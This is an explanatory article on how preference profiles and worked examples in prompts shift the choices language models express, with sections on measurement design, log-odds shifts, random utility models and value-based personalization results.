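# How stated preference profiles and worked examples change the preferences a language model expresses

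## What it means to condition a model's preferences

Conditioning a language model's preferences means adding text to its prompt to change what it chooses, without altering the model itself. For example, a researcher might offer a model a choice between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $5,000. The gamble is worth $2,500 on average, so someone who cares only about averages would take it, though plenty of people would rather have the $1,000. Without conditioning, the researcher just asks the model which option it picks. To condition the model, the researcher can open the prompt with a description of an investor close to retirement who hates losing money and gives up higher returns for certainty. Alternatively, the prompt can show four or five earlier choices between safe and risky options, with the safe one picked each time, before presenting the new choice.

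A model's expressed preference under one of these prompts is whatever its answers favour. The term refers only to the answers, not to an inner state behind them. The plain question shows the model's default, which is what it chooses when the prompt specifies no preference. The description of the investor is a preference profile, and each earlier question together with its choice is a worked example. A profile states the preference directly, but the model has to infer it from worked examples, and the same run of safe choices could come from a dislike of risk or from a habit of picking whichever option comes first.

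A model can express preferences even when its prompt doesn't specify any. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in a foraging game with the persona slot of its prompt left empty. The model chose safer locations than the human players did. A risk-preference parameter fitted to each player averaged 0.65 for the model's simulated players and 0.74 for people, and the simulated players also varied less (a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.33). A cautious profile would push this model roughly where it already leans, so a cautious answer would be weak evidence that the profile had an effect. A gambler's profile would better test the model's steerability, which is how far conditioning can move it from its default to a requested preference.

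### How a prompt changes a choice

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, write this as a conditional probability distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each x is a token. In their example, a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". To produce a reply, the software draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

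The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A prompt changes only the text. Suppose the model chooses the sure $1,000 with probability 0.6 when asked the plain lottery question, and with probability 0.9 when the investor's profile is added. The weights are the same in both cases, so deleting the profile returns the probability to 0.6. When asked the plain question, the model will choose the gamble four times in ten, so a single answer is poor evidence of what it prefers.

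A model's default preferences depend on how developers trained it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual two phases. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, news articles, code and forum threads. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. During post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use.

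A base model doesn't act as an assistant by default. Given the lottery question, it continues the text as some document might, such as a textbook exercise or a forum post by someone who loves casinos. Its default behaviour is therefore a mixture of what many possible writers would say. Before post-training became standard, developers got assistant-like behaviour from base models by conditioning alone. Marks and his co-authors cite a prompt made of fourteen earlier conversations in which the assistant was helpful.

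An instruction-tuned model answers as the assistant from the start. Marks and colleagues argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training mostly refines this one, including its preferences. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, the investor's profile has to compete with preferences the assistant already has.

### Bringing out an ability and overriding a choice

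Worked examples came into general use as a way to get models to do tasks. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, under conditions that differed only in the prompt. "Zero-shot" prompts gave an instruction with no demonstrations, "one-shot" prompts added a single demonstration, and "few-shot" prompts included as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Such a change in behaviour, caused by examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

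Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its examples or recognises one it saw in training. For TriviaQA, the second explanation is hard to reject. A few solved quiz questions do not contain the answer to the next one, so the examples must have helped GPT-3 use what it had already learned.

In the lottery, unlike the quiz, no fact settles whether to take the $1,000. A model that can compute expected values still has to find out whose choice it is making. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls the quiz case capability elicitation, where the examples draw out knowledge or skill that the model already has. The lottery is a case of what the paper calls in-context steerability, where the model must use information in the prompt to override what it would otherwise favour. The paper's example is writing an email in a particular user's style.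 The model has to consider many possible writers and narrow them down as it sees more samples, without settling too early on the most typical one.

Instruction tuning has made examples largely unnecessary for eliciting an ability the model already has, because a tuned model will usually attempt a task from an instruction alone. Examples are still needed to override a model's default behavior, but Sorensen and colleagues found that tuning often weakens a model's response to examples used this way. Conditioning a preference is always a case of overriding. Learning well from examples on tasks with right answers is therefore only weak evidence that a model can take on a preference.

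Instructions in words can be divided in a similar way. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) sorts its benchmarks by whether the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the conversation, fits the model's training or conflicts with it. A request for complicated formatting fits the training and is difficult only because it requires precision. An instruction to act less able than the model is, or to take on a biased persona, conflicts with the model's trained habit of being a helpful assistant. A preference profile may do either, depending on the preference. "Be careful with my savings" probably requires very little beyond what a typical assistant would do anyway.

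### Serving a user, simulating people, studying the model

People condition models for three different reasons, and a prompt that succeeds for one of them can fail for another.

Developers call it personalization when they adapt a model to serve a particular person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as matching a model's output to one individual's preferences, in content and in style. Success is therefore judged by that individual's preferences. An assistant that manages money for the cautious investor should take the sure $1,000 if she would. If the sure amount fell to $50 and she would then gamble, the assistant should gamble too. A model that exaggerated her caution and took the $50 would fail to match her preferences.

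Ziems and colleagues borrow economists' distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which observers infer from behaviour. In their example, a learner keeps asking for direct answers. A model that follows this behaviour gives the answers, while one that follows the aim of learning gives hints. The distinction matters when choosing a prompt, because a profile in the user's own words contains stated preferences, while a record of the user's past choices shows revealed ones. When the two conflict, the developer has to decide which the model should follow.

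Researchers who use a model to simulate people need its answers to match those of a population. This use goes back to the "silicon samples" of Argyle and colleagues, who turned the survey answers of thousands of real Americans into short first-person backstories with details such as ideology, party, race, gender and age. They placed each backstory in GPT-3's prompt and recorded the probability that the model would complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. They did the same for 2012 and 2020, and compared the results with the votes respondents had reported to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey.

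| Election | Republican candidate | Average probability of a Republican vote, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Correlation, all respondents | Correlation, independents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Romney | 0.391 | 0.404 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 2016 | Trump | 0.432 | 0.477 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 2020 | Trump | 0.472 | 0.412 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The correlations are tetrachoric, a measure for pairs of yes-or-no variables. The last column qualifies the close overall match. The backstories included party identification, and for strong partisans the correlation was 0.99 or higher in every year. For independents, whose backstories didn't hint at the answer in this way, it was weak, and in 2020 it was close to zero. Much of the overall agreement probably comes from people whose profile nearly contained the answer.

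Argyle and her co-authors used a standard they called algorithmic fidelity, which requires the patterns linking ideas, attitudes and social background in the model's answers to mirror those in the human groups. They explicitly did not claim that the answers would match those of individuals. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) brought the approach to economics in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, using prompts to give language models preferences much as a theorist assigns them to the agents in an economic model.

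A simulation and a personal assistant can need to respond differently to the same profile. Suppose 70% of investors who fit the cautious description take the $1,000. An assistant that has no other information about its client does best by always taking it, which is right for 70% of such clients. The same model would be inaccurate as a simulation, because it would show every investor taking the money when 30% do not. A model that takes the $1,000 in 70% of runs reproduces the split, but it matches the choice of a randomly chosen investor only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

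Current models tend to give people who share a profile answers that are too similar. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each based on one real participant in the European Social Survey, and put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The attributes in the profile accounted for about 19% of the variance in the real participants' answers. The same attributes produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers. The models' answers were close to what a typical person with the profile would say, but their correlation with the actual participant's answers was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Repeating the questions did not help much, because variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the profile left unexplained. Suchecki and Florès conclude that validation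 should check the spread of answers within a group as well as the averages.

The average itself can mislead. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini simulated respondents to lottery questions from four surveys, and both were more risk-averse than the people they simulated. Both models are now old, and newer ones may differ. Even a close match with human data may not show that the profiles had any effect, because a sample can match people without them. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) shows that agreement between silicon samples and human data varies with the researcher's choice of settings. Some settings predicted the correlations in one half of the human data better than the other half did, and most of these used little or no demographic information.

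Some researchers condition a model to learn about the model itself. Horton and colleagues distinguish this from their own project, which uses models to understand humans. The aim is an accurate, replicable account of how the model's choices depend on its prompt, rather than to satisfy a client or simulate a population. A profile that has no effect on those choices is therefore as much a finding as one that has a large effect. Human data can still serve as a reference point. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares models with 100 human participants, but its main result is that most of the models kept their relative appetite for risk across quite dissimilar tasks.

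A gambling experiment with GPT-4.1 shows why an account of conditioning has to distinguish changed choices from changed preferences. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave the model a poor, middle-class or rich persona in its system prompt and let it play repeated rounds. As the poor persona, it labelled its own strategy risk-seeking in 85% of rounds, and its sessions lasted 34 times as long as the rich persona's. The poor persona's prompt mentioned taking calculated risks, but the researchers argue, fairly, that it didn't prescribe anything so extreme. The prompts plainly changed the model's choices, but it is less clear that they changed its preference for risk. Each persona also came with a bankroll and a goal, and someone with little money and a target to reach may gamble for reasons other than a taste for risk. Varying only the words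 about risk, while keeping the money and the goal fixed, would separate a change in preference from a response to circumstances.

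## Measuring the preference before and after conditioning

To show that a profile or a set of examples changed a model's choices, a researcher has to know what the model chose without them. The researcher also has to rule out effects of layout, because many models favour whichever option comes first. Forced-choice questions, which allow only answers such as "A" or "B", make both tasks easier.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a typical design. They described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the returns vary), told the model to reply with a letter, and ended the prompt with "I choose Option" so that the next token would be the answer. For open-weight models, they read the probability of each letter directly. Companies that keep their weights private often hide these probabilities, so for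 those models Buchanan and Foster had to repeat each question and count the answers, using 20 repeats per question to estimate risk attitudes. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate for a single question. If the true probability is 0.60, the standard error is 0.11.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose the questions. Most should be close calls for the model, because a nearly certain answer carries little information. For sampled answers, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model picks a given option. This is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and about 0.01 when it picks one option 99% of the time. A few questions should have an option that is better in every respect. All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's sample favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, and a cautious profile shouldn't change that. If it does,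 the profile has probably confused the model.

The researcher then records the model's default on every question and counts the replies that are neither A nor B. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B. A profile that makes refusals more common also changes which answers get counted, so the researcher should report the share of replies that are neither A nor B for every condition.

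Each question has to be asked with its options in both orders. Buchanan and Foster tested for position bias by assigning the same portfolio to both letters. A model without this bias would choose each letter half the time, but GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet put nearly all their probability on one letter. The bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, as the researchers point out, but it can decide the answer when the choice is close.

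For a worked example, take the lottery question again, with the sure $1,000 as the target option. These are invented probabilities of choosing it:

| Prompt | Target listed first | Target listed second | Average | Log odds of average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No profile | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Cautious profile | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Gambler's profile | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

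The cautious profile raises the average by 30 percentage points. Listing the target second without the profile and first with it would have given an increase of 55 points.

Log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), measure the shift on a scale with no upper limit. The odds of choosing the target rise from 1.5:1 to 9:1, a factor of 6, so the log odds rise by ln 6, or 1.79. A model that started at 0.90 couldn't gain 30 points, but the same 1.79 increase in log odds would take it to 0.98.

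The position effect has shrunk as well, from a gap of 40 points between the two orders to a gap of 10. Much of that drop comes from compression near the top of the scale. The effect of listing the target first, measured as half the difference in log odds between the two orders, fell from 0.90 before conditioning to 0.60 after. Had it stayed at 0.90, the gap would still have fallen to about 15 points. The profile therefore weakened the position bias by about a third, even though the gap in points fell by three quarters.

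The figures in the table come from averaging the probabilities across orders and then converting the average to log odds. Buchanan and Foster convert first and then average the log odds, which would give a shift of 1.85 here instead of 1.79. The results can differ more when the probability in one order is close to 0 or 1, so the researcher should choose a method before seeing the data. With sampled answers, the log odds are infinite if all 20 agree. A common fix is to add half an answer to the count for each option.

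The gambler's profile in the last row, which tests the opposite direction, moved the model by only 0.61, about a third as far as the cautious profile. A single overall figure would hide that this model is easier to steer toward caution than toward risk.

Finally, the comparison should use held-out questions, ones not used to write the profile or choose the examples. A researcher who tries ten wordings and keeps the one with the largest shift has selected partly for chance, and can measure how much only with new questions. Each question's reversed and reworded versions must stay on the same side of the split. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) followed this rule in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* by keeping all repetitions of a scenario together, so no test scenario appeared in the data they fitted.

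### From choices to hidden scores

A list of shifts describes what happened on particular questions. To predict choices on other questions, researchers usually fit a random utility model, in which each option has a hidden score and the higher score wins more often, but not always:

P(choose R) = σ(β[U(R) − U(S)])

R is the risky gamble and S is the sure $1,000. U(R) and U(S) are their utilities, or hidden scores. The number β sets how closely choices follow these scores. At zero, the model chooses each option with equal probability, and at a very high value it almost always chooses the one with the higher score. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts β[U(R) − U(S)] into the probability of choosing R. Its inverse gives the log odds, so the log odds of choosing R are β[U(R) − U(S)].

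Conditioning can therefore produce the same shift in two ways. In the worked example, the cautious profile may have widened the gap between the scores, or the scores may have stayed the same while β rose about fivefold, making the model more decisive about a preference it already had. Distinguishing the two takes a second question. Suppose the default probability of taking the sure amount in another lottery is 0.40. A higher β alone would lower it to 0.10, whereas a stronger preference for certainty would raise it.

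Buchanan and Foster estimated λ and β separately. They set U = μ − λ(s² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, s is the standard deviation, and λ is risk aversion (they use other letters). All twelve models had a positive λ, ranging from 0.003 for two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Their equivalent of β varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B.

Those figures can make choice shares misleading. The fitted values imply that, offered one portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and another with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation, Llama 3.1 8B would choose the safer one 47% of the time and Gemma 4 31B less than 0.1% of the time. This difference arises mostly because Llama's choices are much closer to random. Llama is also more risk-averse (a λ of 0.009 against 0.004), but that explains very little of the difference, since with Gemma's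 λ it would still choose the safer portfolio 45% of the time.

Some randomness doesn't depend on the scores at all. A model may now and then pick an option arbitrarily, and a lapse rate ε allows for this:

P(choose R) = (1 − ε)σ(β[U(R) − U(S)]) + ε/2

A model with a lapse rate of 0.2 answers at random one time in five, so its choice probability cannot exceed 0.90, however strong its preference. The conditioned model in the worked example might have fully adopted the cautious preference and still be lapsing at this rate.

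Abels and colleagues took this approach furthest by fitting preferences and errors together. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games with a scripted partner, in which they could pay into a common fund, help to avert a shared loss, or draw on a limited resource. The fitted preferences were weights on the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and an environmental outcome. The error terms covered β, lapses, a tendency to repeat the last move, a discount on future rewards, and a failure to look past the current round. The models played under 24 preference profiles and without one.

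The joint model predicted held-out choices better than a version that fixed the preferences at the profile's intended values, even after the researchers refitted the error terms. So some of the departures from the profiles recurred on new scenarios, as a real difference in preference would, and were not just noise. Predictions also got worse when the researchers assumed nearly perfect play. They caution that a joint fit doesn't guarantee a unique division between preference and error. A low contribution to the common fund could reflect selfishness or short-sightedness, and some data sets don't contain enough information to distinguish the two.

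### Is there a single ranking to measure?

Fitting software will return values for U and β whether or not the formula describes the model. The formula always fits a single prompt because of how language models choose tokens. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the log odds between two tokens equal the difference in their logits divided by the sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is mathematically identical to a random utility model. The formula can be tested only when the same scores have to work across separate prompts. If A beats B with log odds of 1, and B beats C with log odds of 1, then A must beat C with log odds of 2, a probability of 0.88, if the formula holds. If the observed probability is 0.60, the fitted scores are a compromise that matches none of the three comparisons, and it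 would be a mistake to read them as the model's preferences.

Buchanan and Foster ran six such checks, based on standard axioms of choice. None of the models reasoned before answering. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Axiom | What it requires | Scores across twelve models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | All probability falls on the permitted letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
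| Monotonicity | A higher return with lower risk is more likely to win | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Majority choices don't go round in a circle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Gradual changes to a portfolio pass through a point of indifference | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the other two alone | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The last row is the most troubling for measuring conditioning in log odds. If every comparison moved equally, Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 would mean that an option nobody should want had moved the log odds by about 2.7, more than the 1.79 produced by the cautious profile in the worked example. A low score may partly reflect decisiveness, since a larger β magnifies any disturbance. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B toward one risk attitude at different strengths, its score fell from 0.95 to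 0.50 as the strength rose from 1 to 4. They conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. A log-odds shift measures intensity, so it needs a control, such as the shift produced by a profile of similar length unrelated to risk.

Their transitivity test uses only which option wins each comparison. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applies a stricter standard that also uses the margins. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. With one hidden score per option, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A should beat C at least 80% of the time. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity, and it holds for any increasing curve in place of σ. If A beat C only 60% of the time, the model would violate it even though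 A still wins, and at 30% the choices would also form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues found a preference cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

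They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each: these dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The models compared every pair of items in both orders and under four wordings. To see how much inconsistency chance could produce, the researchers simulated answers from a single ranking with random noise. The models' violations exceeded the simulated ones in all 28 combinations of model and task, even within one wording and one order. However, a statistically significant excess can still be small. The typical excess ranged from a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

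Their explanation is that a language model may draw each answer from one of several rankings. Suppose it uses A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A a third and C > A > B a third. Each ranking is consistent, but across many answers A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. A mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted held-out pairs as well as or better than a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

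Having several rankings doesn't necessarily mean that a model holds several sets of values, because multiple rankings also appeared on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in some of its rankings and forty-first in another. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns and that nobody has independently validated the rankings. But if the models do have several rankings, a profile might work by making one of them more frequent, and the average shift would look the same as if every score had changed.

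Models' preference judgments remain inconsistent when the prompt states a preference. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel. In some questions, they asked for the most this person would pay for an item. In others, they gave the prices of two items and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

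The two kinds of answer should agree. If a person would pay $400 for a flight that costs $300, and $500 for another that costs $350, the first is worth $100 more to them than it costs and the second $150 more. The second could rise in price by $50 before the person stopped preferring it. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, under nine descriptions. In the 48 comparisons between the two methods, the answers disagreed by more than sampling error in 41.7% of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B and 87.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, with the other models in between. The answers clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons.

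This is a bigger problem for someone who feeds the dollar values into a booking system than for someone who only wants to know which flight the model will choose, because reversals are uncommon. Even the best-fitting set of values missed the models' average answers by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Ford and colleagues used one wording per question type and no human respondents, so their results can't show which answer better reflects the person described, or whether people would be any more consistent.

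### What each measure can hide

A questionnaire is a quicker way to measure a preference than forced choices, but a model that has just read "this investor hates losing money" can agree with "I avoid losses" by restating its prompt, and it may not choose accordingly. Even simple choice tasks can poorly predict behaviour elsewhere. Abels and colleagues gave their models 15 sets of choices, most of them adapted from established tests in economics and psychology. Without a profile, the models weighted their own and a partner's payoff about equally in these choices, but in the games they put almost all of that weight on their own payoff.

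Choice shares are closer to behaviour, but they depend on which questions the researcher asked. A model that takes the safe option 80% of the time may usually take it on every question, or may always take it on four fifths of the questions and never on the rest. These two models would respond differently if the gamble improved. The share also mixes preference with randomness, as the comparison of Llama and Gemma showed.

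A model can score well at matching a target person's decisions by always giving the most common answer, as with the cautious investors. A cautious client's profile therefore has to produce a closer match to her decisions than the model's default does, and it should also do better than a profile written for somebody else. The decisions where she departed from her usual caution are the best test of the profile.

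Free-form answers are closer to what users see, and researchers often have a second model rate them. The ratings then depend partly on the second model, which may rate an answer highly for its cautious language even though the answer recommends the gamble. Chawla and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges made cyclical choices, so that a system's rank depended on which systems it was compared with. Researchers who use such ratings can also extract the final recommendation from each answer and check whether it changed along with the rating.

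None of these measures corrects for a default that already leans the requested way, as Llama's did in the foraging game and as all twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models did toward caution. Log odds can make the problem worse. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 is a shift of 1.65 in log odds, almost as large as the one in the worked example, yet it changes only one answer in 25. If a gambler's profile then lowers the same model's probability to 0.85, the model has shifted in both directions but still takes the sure money 85% of the time. Reports therefore need to give the probabilities beside the shifts, separately for each direction.

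The altruism results of Abels and colleagues show the same problem in real data. On a scale from 0 (only the model's own payoff counts) to 1 (only the partner's does), selfish profiles produced an average of 0.05 in the games and selfless ones 0.93. Both averages match their profiles, but the models already scored close to 0 without a profile, so only the selfless profiles demonstrably changed the scores. In the simpler choice tasks, the default was near the middle and the same profiles gave 0.01 and 0.96, so both had an effect.

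## Stating a preference profile

A profile can state what a person would choose, or it can give facts about that person and leave the model to work out the choice. Suppose the cautious investor is a teacher named Ruth. She prefers a sure $1,000 to a 50% chance of $5,000, but she would take the gamble if the sure amount fell to $50. The table describes her in four ways.

| Form | Ruth's profile | What the model has to guess |
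| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct rule | "Take the sure amount unless the gamble pays more than four times as much on average." | What to do when neither option is certain, or when the choice isn't about money |
| Demographic description | "You are a 63-year-old white woman from Ohio. You are married and politically moderate." | Her whole attitude to risk |
| Weighted values | "Security: very high. Tradition: high. Independence: average. Achievement: low. Wealth: low." | Which values bear on this choice, and how much money security is worth |
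| Biography | "Ruth teaches maths. She lost a third of her savings in 2008 and moved the rest into government bonds. She buys a lottery ticket every Christmas." | Which details reveal a preference, and how strong it is |

Only the rule determines both of Ruth's lottery choices. The gamble is worth $2,500 on average, which is 2.5 times the $1,000 but 50 times the $50. The rule doesn't help if Ruth asks whether to leave her job for a riskier one. Her values also apply to that question, but they don't include how much she would give up for security. The biography has evidence on both sides, because Ruth moved her savings into bonds but also buys lottery tickets. A profile's contents can come from Ruth herself, her past choices or a risk questionnaire.

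### Direct rules

In the original 2023 version of their paper, Horton and colleagues tested one-sentence preferences on GPT-3. The model played six dictator games, in which one player decides how much money both players get. In one game, it could choose $400 for each player, or $400 for itself and $750 for the other player. It played each game without a stated preference and under each of three preferences: "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" and "You only care about your own payoff".

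The most capable version, text-davinci-003, followed these rules almost perfectly. The one clear exception was a game where equality meant both players got nothing. In that game, despite the fairness rule, the model took $200 and gave the other player $800. Three smaller versions of GPT-3 ignored the rules and always picked the option on the left. This was the selfish option, but it also came first, so position bias could have been the cause.

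The result for the total-payoff rule is weaker evidence than it looks, because text-davinci-003 already chose the larger total without any rule. The other two rules did change its choices.

A single rule also removes the variation found among people. In the $400 game, 31% of participants in the original human experiment chose the equal split, whereas a model under one rule gives the same answer nearly every time. A mixture of about 15% fair, 32% total-maximising and 52% selfish players matched the human choices most closely. A separate test is needed to show whether that mixture would fit other games.

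A later version of the paper, with experiments on dozens of models, concludes that simulations are most informative when researchers can write the mechanism as a clear instruction. An economist with a theory to test can do this more easily than someone setting up a personal assistant. Ruth, for example, may not know that her threshold is a factor of four.

### Demographic descriptions and biographies

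A group label leaves the model to infer much more about a person's preferences. Horton and colleagues also asked text-davinci-003 whether a shop could fairly raise the price of its $15 snow shovels after a storm, and gave the model political labels from "socialist" to "libertarian". The model accepted a price of $16 or $20 when labeled a moderate or a libertarian, but called every increase unfair when labeled a conservative. Real conservatives might agree, or the model might have interpreted "conservative" in a less political sense.

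In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of demographic labels in prompts. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls and compared the answers of nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models with those of American demographic groups. To test whether a prompt could steer a model toward a group's views, they chose 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish Americans. They presented each group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, in a reply to a biographical question, and in an instruction to pretend to be a member.

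Their score compares two distributions of answers and takes account of how far apart the answers are:

alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the average number of steps the answers have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

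Eight of the nine models moved closer to the groups named in their prompts, but the gains were modest. They were also similar across groups, so a model that represented some groups badly by default still did. The gains probably overstate the effect of the descriptions, because for each question Santurkar and colleagues kept whichever of the three descriptions came closest to the group's real answers, while the default had only one result. Even three useless descriptions would have shown some improvement under this procedure, since the best of three random changes is usually better than a single one.

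Descriptions of this kind may contain too little information to help much, whichever model is used. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analysed ten datasets in which people had judged texts, for example by rating how toxic a tweet was. They used regression to predict each rating from facts about the rater. Most datasets included only demographics, and a few added attitudes or behaviour. These facts explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the ratings. For comparison, similar facts explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

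Hu and Collier then put the facts into prompts for six models and tested 600 ratings from each of four datasets. The results were mixed. On one toxicity dataset, the share of variance that Llama 2 70B's predictions explained rose from 17% to 40%, while GPT-4's fell from 56% to 53%. Profiles helped most on texts where people often disagreed, but even there the gain was small. On survey questions, the models predicted answers better when the profile facts were more closely related to the answer. The best 70-billion-parameter model captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. Since that model already gets most of what it can from the profile, a better model would improve predictions only a little, and adding more relevant facts would improve them more.

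In 2023 the worry was that models responded too little to demographic descriptions. By 2026 Suchecki and Florès had found that models' answers depended too heavily on the attributes in the profile. Newer models can therefore change their answers a lot in response to a demographic profile and still be wrong about the individual.

A biography can supply facts that demographics lack, but researchers who need thousands of biographies often have a language model write them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that the usual ad hoc ways of generating these personas lead to systematic biases in the simulations that use them. If a model invents Ruth's losses in 2008 from her age and home state, the detail looks like evidence about her but is only a prediction about people like her. A biography is more informative than a demographic description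 only if the added facts come from the person.

### Measured values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, based their profiles on questionnaire answers from 959 people in a nationally representative American sample. Each of the 57 items describes someone, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them from 1 to 6. The answers give scores on 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including personal security, tradition, achievement and caring for others. The researchers expressed each score relative to the respondent's own average, so a negative score means that the respondent cares less about that value than about the 19 values on average. They then selected 152 profiles, eight for each value, that differed from one another as much as possible.

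They then had language models write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. For each request, another model rated the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying this rating by the person's score gives the value's priority for that request:

s = u × r

Here u is the person's score and r is the relevance. Suppose Ruth asks whether to put her savings into a friend's business. These are invented scores:

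| Value | Ruth's score (u) | Relevance (r) | Priority (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tradition | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal security | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Independence | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Achievement | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |

The prompt would tell the model that Ruth strongly values security and independence, and that achievement matters less to her. It would leave out tradition, her highest-scoring value, because tradition has no bearing on the request. The method always picks the two relevant values with the highest scores and adds at most two relevant values with negative scores.

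Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared this targeted prompt with three others: one without a profile, one with the person's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation, and one with all 19 values sorted into five levels of priority. They also tried activation steering, which adds a vector for each chosen value to the model's internal activations as it writes, and LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained separately for each value. In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20,064 answers under each form of personalization. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer reflected each value, and the main measure was the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's own scores, counting only the relevant values. GPT-4o rated the logic of the advice from 1 to 5.

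| Method | Correlation with the person's values | Logic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No profile | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Targeted values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and targeted values | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| LoRA adapters and targeted values | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The demographic profile made almost no difference. The targeted prompt contained less information than the complete list of values but did better, and it did about as well as the trained adapters. The four prompts ranked in the same order on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with correlations of 0.06, 0.07, 0.21 and 0.35.

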